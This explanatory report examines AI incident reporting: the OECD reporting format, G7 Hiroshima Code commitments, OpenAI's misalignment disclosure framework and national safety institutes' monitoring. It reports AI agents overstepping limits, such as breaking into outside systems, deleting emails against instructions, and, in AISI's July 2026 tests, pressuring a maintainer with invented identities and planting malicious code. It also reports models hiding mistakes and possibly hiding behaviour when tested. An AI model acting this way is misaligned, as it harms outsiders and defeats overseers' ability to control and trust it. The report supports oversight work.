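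Even if everyone filled in the name, the entries might not match because the field is open text. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a model's name often isn't enough to act on. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, a programming interface or another company's product. A developer needs the version and the route of access to fix a problem, but the OECD's format has no separate field for the route.

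Keeping these items optional makes sense for victims, who often do not know which model harmed them and would have to guess or give up if a field were mandatory. But developers can look up the version in their own records. The form already identifies submitters who work for the developer, so an authority could require the name, version, date and country from them and let everyone else tick "unknown". Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more items mandatory, but building this rule into the common format would have been better, because tracing a model across borders only works if most countries adopt the rule.

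The format also has no item for whether the system was still in testing. The lowest option for breadth of deployment is "pilot project", and the list of business functions includes research and development, so a developer could use either item to hint at a test, or explain it in the description. This gap matters for frontier models because some of the worst intrusions of 2026 began in test environments.

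### A celebrity scam on the form

The OECD's web post *From deepfake scams to biased AI* explains the framework to the public, starting with the case of a woman who lost 830,000 euros to fraudsters. They used deepfake videos and AI-generated images to convince her that she was in contact with Brad Pitt, and asked for small sums at first, then larger ones. The OECD does not fill in its own form for this case, but the mandatory part could look like this.

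| Mandatory item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Deepfake scam using Brad Pitt's likeness |
| Description | Fraudsters posed as the actor online and persuaded a woman to send them money |
| Link to the AI system | Overreliance and intentional misuse |
| Submitter | The woman herself, as an "affected stakeholder" |
| Supporting material | Her messages, the videos and the payment records |
| Severity | Incident or serious incident |
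| Type of harm | Economic; psychological |

The woman could fill in most of this in a few minutes. Severity is harder, because she would have to judge whether losing 830,000 euros makes an incident "serious", and another victim might judge the same loss differently. The option for the link to the AI system is also crude, because "overreliance and intentional misuse" is a single choice that covers both a criminal who fakes a video and a lawyer who trusts a chatbot's invented citations. The submitter can add an explanation, but anyone counting deliberate frauds would have to read every explanation.

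The woman could also fill in several optional items. She could enter her loss under quantification of harm, "content generation" as the system's task, and "consumer" as the type of person affected. Under actions taken, she could mention that the authorities are trying to recover her money.

The fields for the system's name and developer would probably stay blank. The OECD's account does not identify the software behind the images, and the victim may never find out. Without those details, her report would not help anyone notice if the same image generator had been used in 50 other scams. The field for the organisation that "developed and/or deployed" the system is also confusing here, since the fraudsters deployed it.

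The form has no field for the companies in between, such as the platform that carried the conversation and the bank that sent the payments. Either might have been able to interrupt the scam, and a regulator would probably want to question both. The woman could name them in the description, but a filter by company would miss them there. The way the demands grew over time would also have to go in the description, though it might be the most useful detail for a bank that wants to detect the next case.

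### How other templates differ

Sidhu and colleagues compare the OECD's format with two others. The European Commission has drafted templates for reports under the EU's AI Act. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed what reports should contain under a mandatory scheme that would include near misses.

The Commission's template has separate dates for when an incident started, ended and was detected, while the OECD's has one optional date for the first known occurrence. For the breach of the Australian health portal, the OECD's date field would contain only June 2026, and the two months before OpenAI noticed would appear only if someone described them. But as Sidhu and colleagues point out, the Commission has not formally defined its dates, so the "end" could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm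 stopped.

The Commission asks for the AI system's EU database number, serial or batch number, and software and firmware versions. These details identify a particular product, such as a medical device on a hospital ward, but serial and batch numbers make little sense for a model that people use over the internet. CSET would ask for technical documents, including model cards, in which developers describe a model and its limits. The OECD focuses more on the circumstances of use: how much autonomy the system had, what rights people had to use it and whether several AI systems interacted.

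The Commission expects reporting to continue after the first notice. It begins with open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive root cause to a final report. The OECD and CSET instead try to sort causes into detailed categories from the start. That makes reports easier to compare, but early explanations are often wrong. In the hospital case, a first report might give human error as the cause because of the weak password, and investigators might later find from the agent's logs that it had gone well beyond its task. The OECD's format has no item to mark a report as preliminary or to link it to a later one. Sidhu and colleagues propose labelling each report as initial, follow-up or final, with a shared number to connect them.

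The OECD's format covers impact better than the Commission's. Sidhu and colleagues say the Commission focuses narrowly on users of the system, whereas the OECD's options for those affected include children, workers, businesses and governments. This wider list suits an intrusion much better, because the hospital and its patients were never users of the agent. CSET adds measures such as how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can remedy it. A reporter may be unable to judge these in the first days, and Sidhu and colleagues suggest making such fields optional or leaving them for a later report.

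They attribute the variation to a lack of agreement about what incident reports are for. A report can give investigators enough detail to work out the cause, or alert them to a case worth investigating. Many reports together can also reveal patterns. The OECD's format is best suited to finding patterns because it has standard options for sectors, harms and people. It would work even better for this if the developer had to identify the model.

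### Who uses it at the end of 2026

The OECD planned to test the format through the direct submissions it is developing for AIM. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* described these submissions as "currently being developed" in September 2025 and still did on 2 December 2026. The OECD had also yet to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to AIM.

That page is out of date in other respects, so a submission channel could have opened without being mentioned there. But in September 2026 the OECD's topic page also still described a monitor that tracks incidents "as reported in the press". Longpre and colleagues say in their survey that the OECD has a reporting form, but they link to the 2025 paper, not to a form that anyone could submit. On this evidence, AIM does not accept open submissions and has not added rulings or regulators' decisions as a source.

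AIM uses part of the reporting framework, since its language model fills in some of the framework's fields. But this does not show whether victims, companies or officials can complete the form or would want to.

Perset and colleagues also encouraged national authorities to test the format. There is no public evidence that any government has done so or adopted it for its own scheme. A ministry may be testing it privately, but other countries cannot learn from unpublished results. The Commission drafted templates with different fields, even though one of its officials co-chaired the OECD's expert group. The EU and California have already put reporting duties into law, so some of the late and costly alignment the OECD hoped to avoid now seems likely.

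The format has had more influence on technical standards. In spring 2025 the OECD asked the AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, to turn it into a standard. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, Garris's slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, describes a working draft with 36 data elements instead of the OECD's 29. Garris edits the draft and aims to keep it compatible with the OECD's format. It has to go through several more drafts, and the target date is October 2027.

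The draft is also broader than the original proposal. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, the British standards body's notice of that proposal, limited the scope to incidents "that have occurred". The 2026 draft defines an AI incident as an event that "results or can result in harm", with a note that this includes near misses. An event that the OECD would call a hazard could therefore be an incident under the standard, so two countries could use compatible forms and still count different things. Garris lists who has to report, to whom and when as outside the standard's scope.

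ETSI, a European standards body, has moved faster. In March 2026 it published *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), on a global framework for describing incidents, and Part 2, on a common container for the reports. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that the OECD's framework "kicked off" the work at ETSI and ISO. He founded the AI Incident Database, one of the framework's four sources, so he has some stake in the framework's success, but Garris's account supports his claim about ISO.

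Other people building reporting tools have borrowed selectively from the OECD's framework. Longpre and colleagues consulted two OECD representatives when they designed FLARE-AI, a free tool that lets someone send one report to several developers, agencies and databases. It has six required fields and shows further questions only where they are relevant. For its categories of harm, the team drew on AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents, rather than the OECD's list.

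McGregor suggests that a finished format can go unused because a detailed record of harm is useful evidence for anyone who sues the company that wrote it. In March 2026 an American jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and plaintiffs in about two thousand similar lawsuits were waiting for the outcome. The OECD's form includes the type of harm, the size of the loss and whether the AI system was the "direct cause", which is much of what a claimant's lawyer would want to know. McGregor notes that companies do collect user complaints and bug reports but avoid calling them incidents.

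He also says that governments have long collected information on software vulnerabilities, which companies mostly accept as useful to everyone. Gathering evidence that could make powerful companies liable meets more resistance, so he advises governments to start with AI security incidents and expand later. That would be easier politically, but it would leave out many of the cases for which the OECD designed its form, including the biased hiring tools and the wrongful arrest described in its own post.

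## What have AI companies promised to share about incidents under the G7 Hiroshima Code?

Developers hold most of the evidence about how their models fail, so outsiders depend heavily on what they agree to share. Companies that follow the Hiroshima Code promise to watch for incidents after releasing a system and to work towards sharing information about them, but they don't promise to report any particular incident to any particular body. Some companies have since made more specific promises. OpenAI made the most detailed one in September 2026, setting deadlines for publishing simple cases but not complex ones such as break-ins at other organisations.

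### Two actions out of eleven

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023) lists 11 actions, two of which deal directly with incidents.

Under Action 2, organisations should identify and mitigate vulnerabilities "and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse, after deployment". They should monitor a system once people are using it, keep records of reported incidents and deal with the risks those incidents reveal. The G7 also encourages them to help users and outside researchers report problems, for example by offering prizes.

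Under Action 4, organisations should work towards "responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" with other companies, governments, civil society and academia. The information can include test results, security risks, dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get around safeguards. Companies should also share it with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate", and their reporting should protect intellectual property.

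*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists seven choices in designing a reporting system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, whether harm must have occurred, how to enforce reporting, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. The G7 stated a goal (safer, more secure and more trustworthy AI) and said who should report, but left most of the rest to the companies. The Code doesn't define an incident, set a level of harm that triggers a report, name an office to receive reports, or set a deadline or penalty. Because it uses the phrases "where appropriate" and "as appropriate", companies can also decide whether to report at all.

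In the invented hospital case, the developer could follow Actions 2 and 4 and never tell the hospital. Action 2 applies only after deployment, and the agent was still being tested. Action 4 is broad enough to cover tests, but the G7's list of recipients does not mention the people or organisations that an incident affects. The developer could describe the break-in to a few rival firms months later, leave out the hospital's name and reasonably claim to have done what Action 4 requires. The break-in might breach Action 1, under which testing should take place in secure environments, but nobody is responsible for checking.

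The G7 meant the Code to be temporary. It called on organisations to follow the Code's actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". It also promised to propose ways of monitoring whether organisations put the Code into practice, which led to the OECD's questionnaire.

### How actions became questions

The OECD piloted the Hiroshima reporting framework in mid-2024 and launched it on 7 February 2025, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The framework groups the Code's 11 actions under seven themes, one of which combines organisational governance with incident management. The G7 wrote that organisations should monitor for incidents. The OECD asks them to describe how they put such actions into practice and publishes their answers.

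An organisation can therefore answer honestly without mentioning any incident it has had. The developer in the hospital case might write that staff log suspected incidents, a safety team reviews them within a day and senior managers hear about serious ones. This could be true whether the team had reviewed one break-in or 50. The OECD invites organisations to update their reports once a year, so even a company that chose to mention the break-in might not do so for months.

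OpenAI's answer to a different questionnaire is an example of such a description. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked developers how they respond to incidents. OpenAI described formal response plans, thresholds for escalating a problem and staff on call. The only event it mentioned was its withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering, which it had already written about publicly.

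Descriptions of procedures are still useful because outsiders can hold a company to what it said. If a company says that senior managers hear about serious incidents within a day, for example, outsiders can challenge it if it later emerges that they heard after a month. But outsiders cannot tell in advance whether the procedure works. The *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), from a roundtable held by the policy non-profit The Future Society, lists "Response capacity exists on paper only" among its main points, a problem that a questionnaire about procedures would not reveal.

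### The first round: 19, 20 or 25 reports

Nineteen organisations submitted reports between February and April 2025, according to the OECD post *Shaping trustworthy AI*. They came from Japan, the United States, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Romania and Israel, and ranged from large technology firms to small advisory and research bodies. None came from China or from France, where Mistral is based.

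Later figures differ. The OECD's full analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20 organisations, according to its abstract. However, *Inside AI risk management* gives 25 reports for 2025 and describes all of them as analysed in the full analysis. Organisations can submit at any time, so most likely one more report arrived before the OECD finished its analysis and five more came in later that year. If so, 25 is the right total for 2025, but the published findings are based on 20.

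The early findings on incidents are brief. *Shaping trustworthy AI* reports that most organisations had built AI risks into their risk management or set up separate AI governance, generally with incident response protocols. It also describes incident management as "becoming increasingly transparent", since several companies publish updates and exchange information about threats. This is weak evidence of a trend because there were no earlier rounds of reports for comparison. The phrase "several companies" also doesn't show whether frontier developers were among them.

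According to the same post, companies that sell to consumers often publish documents about their systems' limits and risks, while those that sell to other businesses often share this information privately with their clients. If companies also share information about incidents only with their clients, a bank that rents a model might hear about a failure that a hospital using a rival product never learns of.

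The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reports also vary in length. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon's at 23 pages, Hitachi's at 18 and that of ABEJA, a medium-sized Japanese company, at 10. Each report has to cover all seven themes, from security to the use of AI for the public good, so incidents can take up only a small part of it.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a shorter second version of the framework in late May 2026, with incident management still in the same theme as governance. Several questions now combine tick boxes with free text, so the OECD can count how many organisations report a practice and readers can see how each one carries it out. This was a sensible change, since participants in the first round had asked for structured answers. But a tick shows only that a company says it has a procedure, and the framework still has no place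 to file an individual incident.

The Code is meant for organisations that develop the most advanced systems, but the OECD also designed version 2.0 of the framework to attract companies that use AI, especially small and medium-sized firms. IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) reports that more than 50 companies had promised to take part by the launch. OpenText, a Canadian data-management company that joined, says in its press release (2026) that organisations can use the framework to "demonstrate alignment" with the Code. That claim is too generous, because organisations describe their own practices, which doesn't prove that they follow the Code.

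The OECD had received 31 reports by the end of September. Even if all of them came from companies that made the promise in May, about 20 of those companies had not yet reported. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so the missing ones are not late, and it will include those it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next full analysis.

The OECD has published two posts on these reports, in November and December 2026. The second, Russo and Choi's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), covers AI agents, which 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy. Of those 26, 20 report specific ways of identifying agent risks, and 16 describe how they manage those risks over a system's lifetime.

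Only eight of the 26 organisations describe a risk assessment that goes beyond the model to the tools it can use, the data it can access and the systems it connects to. One very small company checks each tool for "what it could do without human action". This broader assessment might have helped in the hospital case, where the danger came from an agent with a route to the internet and an incomplete dataset. A test of the model on its own could easily have missed that danger. The other 18 may carry out such assessments without having described them, so eight is a minimum.

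These counts give a tiny firm the same weight as a frontier developer. That is reasonable for studying good practice across the economy, but less useful for frontier models, where the answers of half a dozen companies matter more than the average of all 31.

### What the frontier developers offered in 2025

The Future of Life Institute compared individual companies' public commitments with the EU's code of practice, which has detailed steps for reporting serious incidents to authorities. It found no information on any framework for reporting such incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. A company may have had an unpublished framework, but outsiders could not have held the company to it.

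The Institute did find some related promises and publications.

| Company | Promise to notify a government | Public reports on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Will notify a US government body if a model needs more than its second tier of safeguards | March and August 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | "Aims" to share information if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | January 2025 |
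| OpenAI | None found | Eight between February 2024 and October 2025 |
| Meta | None found | Quarterly reports on its platforms, none on frontier models |
| xAI | None found | None found |

The promises to notify governments depend on whether a model reaches a certain level of capability, so they could apply even if no incident has occurred. They would not cover an intrusion by a model below that level. The misuse reports describe actual events, but they deal with people who use a model for fraud, hacking or propaganda. Nobody was using the model this way in the hospital case, because the agent broke in while carrying out an ordinary task for its own developer.

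For the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the Institute listed legal duties to report unlawful content and misuse by users. Z.ai also described its procedures more concretely than OpenAI did. It said it could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, had held a live emergency drill in the past year, had named an incident commander and had set up a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about particular risks. These are survey claims, but an inspector could check each of them.

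### Sharing among competitors

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 comes closest to the exchange among developers in Action 4. According to the Future of Life Institute, its members agreed to share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and flaws that could compromise the safety or security of AI
- threats that involve unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them
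- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society

The agreement is limited to national security and public safety, including advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A biased hiring tool would presumably fall outside it. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers is harder to classify, because the category for unauthorised access covers attacks on models rather than attacks by them. The developer could still report the flaw that let the agent out of its test, or report the agent's ability to break in as a dangerous capability.

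If the developer did so, engineers at the other member companies could check their own test environments within days, without waiting for a public report. This speed is an advantage of a small, trusted group. But the Institute found it "unclear" how the agreement works in practice, so outsiders cannot tell how often members share such information. It also found no public evidence that xAI, which is not a member, systematically shares such information with other companies.

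### OpenAI's deadlines

OpenAI published its own rules for public disclosure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September 2026, two months after its models broke into Hugging Face. The company had previously disclosed misalignment irregularly, often waiting until it could combine several cases in one report or add them to the documentation for a new model.

OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Its reporting rules cover unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, at any stage from development to deployment. An incident can qualify even if it caused no harm and is not part of a wider pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals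 six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The hospital case clearly falls within these rules, but most of the other definitions and promises exclude it or leave its status doubtful.

Any employee can flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether anyone outside the company was affected. They decide whether to disclose the case, and they assign it to one of three tracks.

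| Track | Type of case | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, generally with third parties involved | No fixed limit |

Under OpenAI's rules, a published incident report should explain what happened, whether anyone was harmed and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* reports that OpenAI means to publish before it has fully explained or fixed a problem. That should help other developers, who may see the same behaviour in their own models while OpenAI is still looking for the cause. The six cases OpenAI released with the rules include models hiding mistakes from users.

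The track for incidents that affect other organisations has no deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The public could therefore wait indefinitely to hear about a model that broke into a hospital, although it should hear within days about one that invented a figure in a test.

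Withholding the details from the public makes sense while the hospital is still vulnerable. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, though legal and security obligations can delay publication. But these reasons for delay don't explain why there is no deadline for telling the hospital.

The criteria also give OpenAI a lot of discretion. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) says the company will prioritise new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. These priorities suit researchers, who learn little from repeated examples of the same mistake, better than they suit victims. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the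 spring and that the company had known but kept quiet. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Under the new rules, the lack of a security breach would no longer exclude such a case, but its similarity to earlier behaviour could still make it a low priority.

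Employees who think colleagues have wrongly kept a case private can take it to senior leadership, but nobody outside the company has a say in whether it is published. The deadlines also do not help with incidents that OpenAI has not noticed yet. The earliest of the six cases dates from October 2025, about 11 months before it was published.

OpenAI made a further promise in October 2026, after one of its agents had breached an Australian government portal. Singapore had asked AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI promised to alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore as soon as it was "confident" that an incident had occurred, but did not commit to a timeline. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that some governments want a thorough analysis first while others want to know at once. A short first notice followed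 by a full analysis would satisfy both.

### Can reporting stay voluntary?

Voluntary promises can cover events that are hard to define in law. OpenAI's framework includes harmless misbehaviour during training, which may be the earliest sign of a problem that later causes harm. A legal duty to report every such case would create the excessive volume of reports that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. Companies can also revise their own rules quickly and apply them in every country where they operate.

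Participants in the Hiroshima framework said that filling in the first version also helped them coordinate internally and clarify who was responsible for what. Brookings, the American think tank that published Bogen and colleagues' study, expects business customers to use the reports to compare AI products. Customers with large contracts could put pressure on suppliers that give vague answers. So far, though, these benefits are for companies that want to manage risks better, and a hospital would not learn from the reports that an agent had been on its server.

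In healthcare, voluntary reporting led to missed incidents and to data that analysts could not compare, according to CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. AI already has both problems. OpenAI acknowledged some intrusions only after others had made them public, including one at RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express. Disclosures are also hard to compare. OpenAI warned that its six cases did not show how often its models misbehave, and no other developer has to use the same criteria.

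A company that discloses more incidents than its competitors looks worse than they do. OpenAI's six reports led to a day of headlines about rogue AI, while a developer that found the same behaviour and did not report it got none. Goodwill may lead companies to disclose anyway for a while, particularly after a scandal, but it is a weak basis for a system that has to work every year. Requiring every developer to report would remove much of this disadvantage.

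The Forum also worries that legal duties discourage sharing. That is plausible for early warnings and partly understood flaws, so there is a good case for keeping that sharing voluntary. The argument is much weaker for a confirmed break-in at another organisation, because the victim needs to know about it whether or not the developer is comfortable sharing.

The companies' statements also suggest the Code has not been enough. Since 2023, Action 4 has called on developers to set up or join efforts to develop shared standards. Almost three years later, Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin there was still no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI now wants to develop common criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. In October, Lehane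 said OpenAI supported reporting rules in legislation or regulation, and that governments should set their own deadlines.

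## What do national safety institutes learn about models after release?

National safety institutes learn about AI models mostly by testing them, often before release, so governments can learn about models without waiting for companies to share information. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also studies how people use AI systems, and in July 2026 it had to investigate an incident that arose in one of its own tests. The EU AI Office has the clearest mandate to learn about other organisations' incidents, because the AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the office.

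### Four ways to learn about a model

In the invented hospital case, a test before release might reveal that the agent guesses passwords when it runs out of data. A test after release might show whether the safeguards on the public version prevent this. A study of how companies use similar agents might find that many give them open access to the internet. An institute would learn that this agent entered this hospital's server only from an incident report.

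*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) explains that tests before release cannot fully predict what happens afterwards. Risks depend on how a system interacts with people and society, and connecting it to new tools can extend its abilities unpredictably. An institute that tests an agent with a web browser may learn little about what the agent would do with access to hospital records.

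The table gives examples of each activity. A dash means that the question is open, not that nobody does the work.

| Activity | United Kingdom | United States | Other institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes, under voluntary agreements | Yes, including a joint test with Britain in 2024 | – |
| Testing after release | Partly: the July 2026 runs used configurations that are not on sale | – | Singapore: advice on testing complete systems |
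| Studying use | Yes: research on agent tools, and funding for work on real-world misbehaviour | – | – |
| Receiving or investigating incident reports | AISI investigated its own incident; the government is considering a reporting scheme | Guidance for organisations that respond to incidents | EU AI Office: receives reports by law. Japan: guidance on incident response |

AISI published the joint test of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI's tests before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. The institutes of South Korea, Canada and Australia also belong to the Network, which works jointly on testing methods.

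AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. This research mission does not in itself make AISI the office a company would call after a break-in.

### What people connect to their agents

AISI's Societal Resilience Team comes closest to post-deployment monitoring. According to AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, the team monitors the deployment of frontier AI in different settings and gives the government risk assessments. It started with four areas:

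- overreliance on AI for critical decisions, such as managing an energy grid
- emotional dependence on chatbots and AI companions
- fraud and other crime
- instability in financial markets

The team picked serious harms that it thought it could track. None of its four areas centres on an agent that breaks into another organisation's computers while doing an ordinary task, though the team is also interested in a broader range of risks.

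AISI and the Bank of England have studied what people allow agents to do. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* analyses 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools use MCP, an open standard that connects agents to outside software such as a calendar, a web browser or a cryptocurrency wallet. The tools are on public platforms, so AISI could count them and their downloads without asking an AI company for data.

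Early in a 16-month period, most of the tools people downloaded for AI agents helped them read files or analyse data. Over the period, tools that let agents act, for example by running code or controlling a computer, rose from 24% to 65% of monthly downloads. General-purpose tools for unconstrained environments such as the open web grew from 41% to 50%. Software development and IT still accounted for 90% of downloads, but the number of MCP servers (the programs that provide the tools) that could make payments rose from 46 to over 1,200 in a year.

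In Mengesha and colleagues' terms, these figures measure exposure rather than harm. A download does not prove that anyone used the tool, and a private tool inside a hospital or an AI company would not appear in the data. AISI also warns that its regional figures probably reflect a largely Western user base. This kind of study still fills a gap, because exposure is very hard to estimate from news reports.

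### Misbehaviour that users post online

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for misbehaviour in conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and AISI backed the research, according to Common Dreams. They define scheming as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what a system's developers or deployers want. They also counted related behaviour that wasn't concealed, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

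Their software collected posts that contained an image or a link to a shared chat, screened them and scored the evidence out of nine. The team counted cases that scored at least five and merged duplicates. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 from more than 183,000 transcripts. In one, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, a coding agent deleted a company's live systems, including two and a half years of student submissions. Most harms were minor or easy to reverse, and the team found no catastrophic cases.

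Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have started using agents more or posting better evidence, so the figures do not show that each agent became more likely to misbehave.

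The method is faster than waiting for press reports, and it can find incidents too technical or too small to make the news. In July 2026, the Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI funds, counted over 300 incidents, nearly double the June figure. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AIM entry with a machine-written summary, reports that count. Because AIM gave all of these incidents a single entry, anyone adding up AIM's entries would count them as one event.

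Transcript monitoring still depends on a user noticing something and posting it. Screenshots can be fake, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider shared chat links reliable because users cannot alter them. Monitoring would find nothing in the hospital case because no outside user saw the transcript.

### The runs of 25 to 28 July 2026

AISI's clearest evidence of agents acting against outsiders came from a test that went wrong. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent must solve a security challenge such as finding protected data. It tested seven models over 122 runs.

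AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work much as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that normally block dangerous activity. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from the rest of AISI's systems.

In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, directed at real people and organisations on the live internet.

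| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

A Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who reviewed changes. It also tried to persuade other people to run harmful code and left instructions for other AI systems. One agent offered to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone.

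The reviewer rejected the code and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so the event would probably be a hazard under the OECD's definition. It fits the AI Incident Database's definition of near harm well, because a person outside the system stopped it. Scientific American reports that AISI called the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

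AISI noticed the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. It stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Staff then reviewed the transcripts of all 122 runs, using both software scans and expert readers.

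The task was part of the cause. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had what they needed. AISI had not explicitly told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had previously been unclear whether models trained to behave well needed to be told.

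Before publishing its account, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the software project. The two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had interacted with. AISI also contacted other affected parties and planned an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models. Notifying affected people before publication is better than finding them afterwards, but the *Incident Report* gives no dates for these notices, so readers cannot tell how long those people waited.

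### From a test to a released model

The July runs show that at least two frontier models could take harmful action against outsiders without being asked, but not how often they would do so in normal use. The rate for Mythos 5, nine of 43 runs (21%), is a poor estimate of risk even for the same test. Some runs had faulty instructions, and the runs were not independent because later agents reused what an earlier one had left.

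AISI also does not know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and its early findings are mixed. An agent that mistakes a software maintainer for a character in an exercise might behave differently in an office, though the maintainer would have had to deal with malicious code either way. A test that found no problem would also have been hard to interpret because, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out, models may recognise a test and hide behaviour that they would show elsewhere.

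AISI's test conditions may most closely match those inside AI companies. Customers do not normally get these models with the cyber classifiers switched off, and AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But developers run their own tests with safeguards removed, and AISI concludes that harm can arise when capable agents exceed their authority in internal research or other privileged settings. AISI's study of agent tools suggests that the other main condition, open internet access, is already common among ordinary users. The July runs are therefore more relevant to internal use than to a chatbot on a phone, but they also matter for anyone who gives an agent a browser and a difficult task.

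AISI has promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and checks that tasks are solvable as intended. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. AISI could find older incidents, because it discovered this one only when the agent's network traffic looked unusual.

### American guidance for responders

The American institute has no comparable public account of an incident in its own tests. Its recent work on incidents has mostly been about helping other organisations respond. In March 2026, when its name was still the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for it:

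- adoption of AI across the US economy
- international conditions that favour American AI
- competition with China
- secure deployment of American AI
- protection of American AI from adversaries

Incident work could fit under secure deployment, but the list does not mention receiving reports.

Under the government's AI Action Plan, NIST is to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that incident response teams have standards, methods and equipment that cover AI. NIST held a workshop on 14 May 2026 to present a roadmap, compare existing guidance and find gaps.

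Raunak and Cihon opened the workshop with two proposed categories of AI incident (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). In the first, someone attacks an AI system, for example by stealing a model or corrupting its training data. In the second, the AI system causes harm through misuse or malfunction. The hospital case fits neither, because nobody attacked the agent and the working definition of the second category requires that harm has occurred. The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover such cases under the term "control incident".

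NIST planned two sets of guidance on how organisations should respond, one for each category, with the second focused on harm to national security and public safety. Neither set would provide NIST with incident reports, so it could not use the guidance to find out whether the same model had failed at ten companies.

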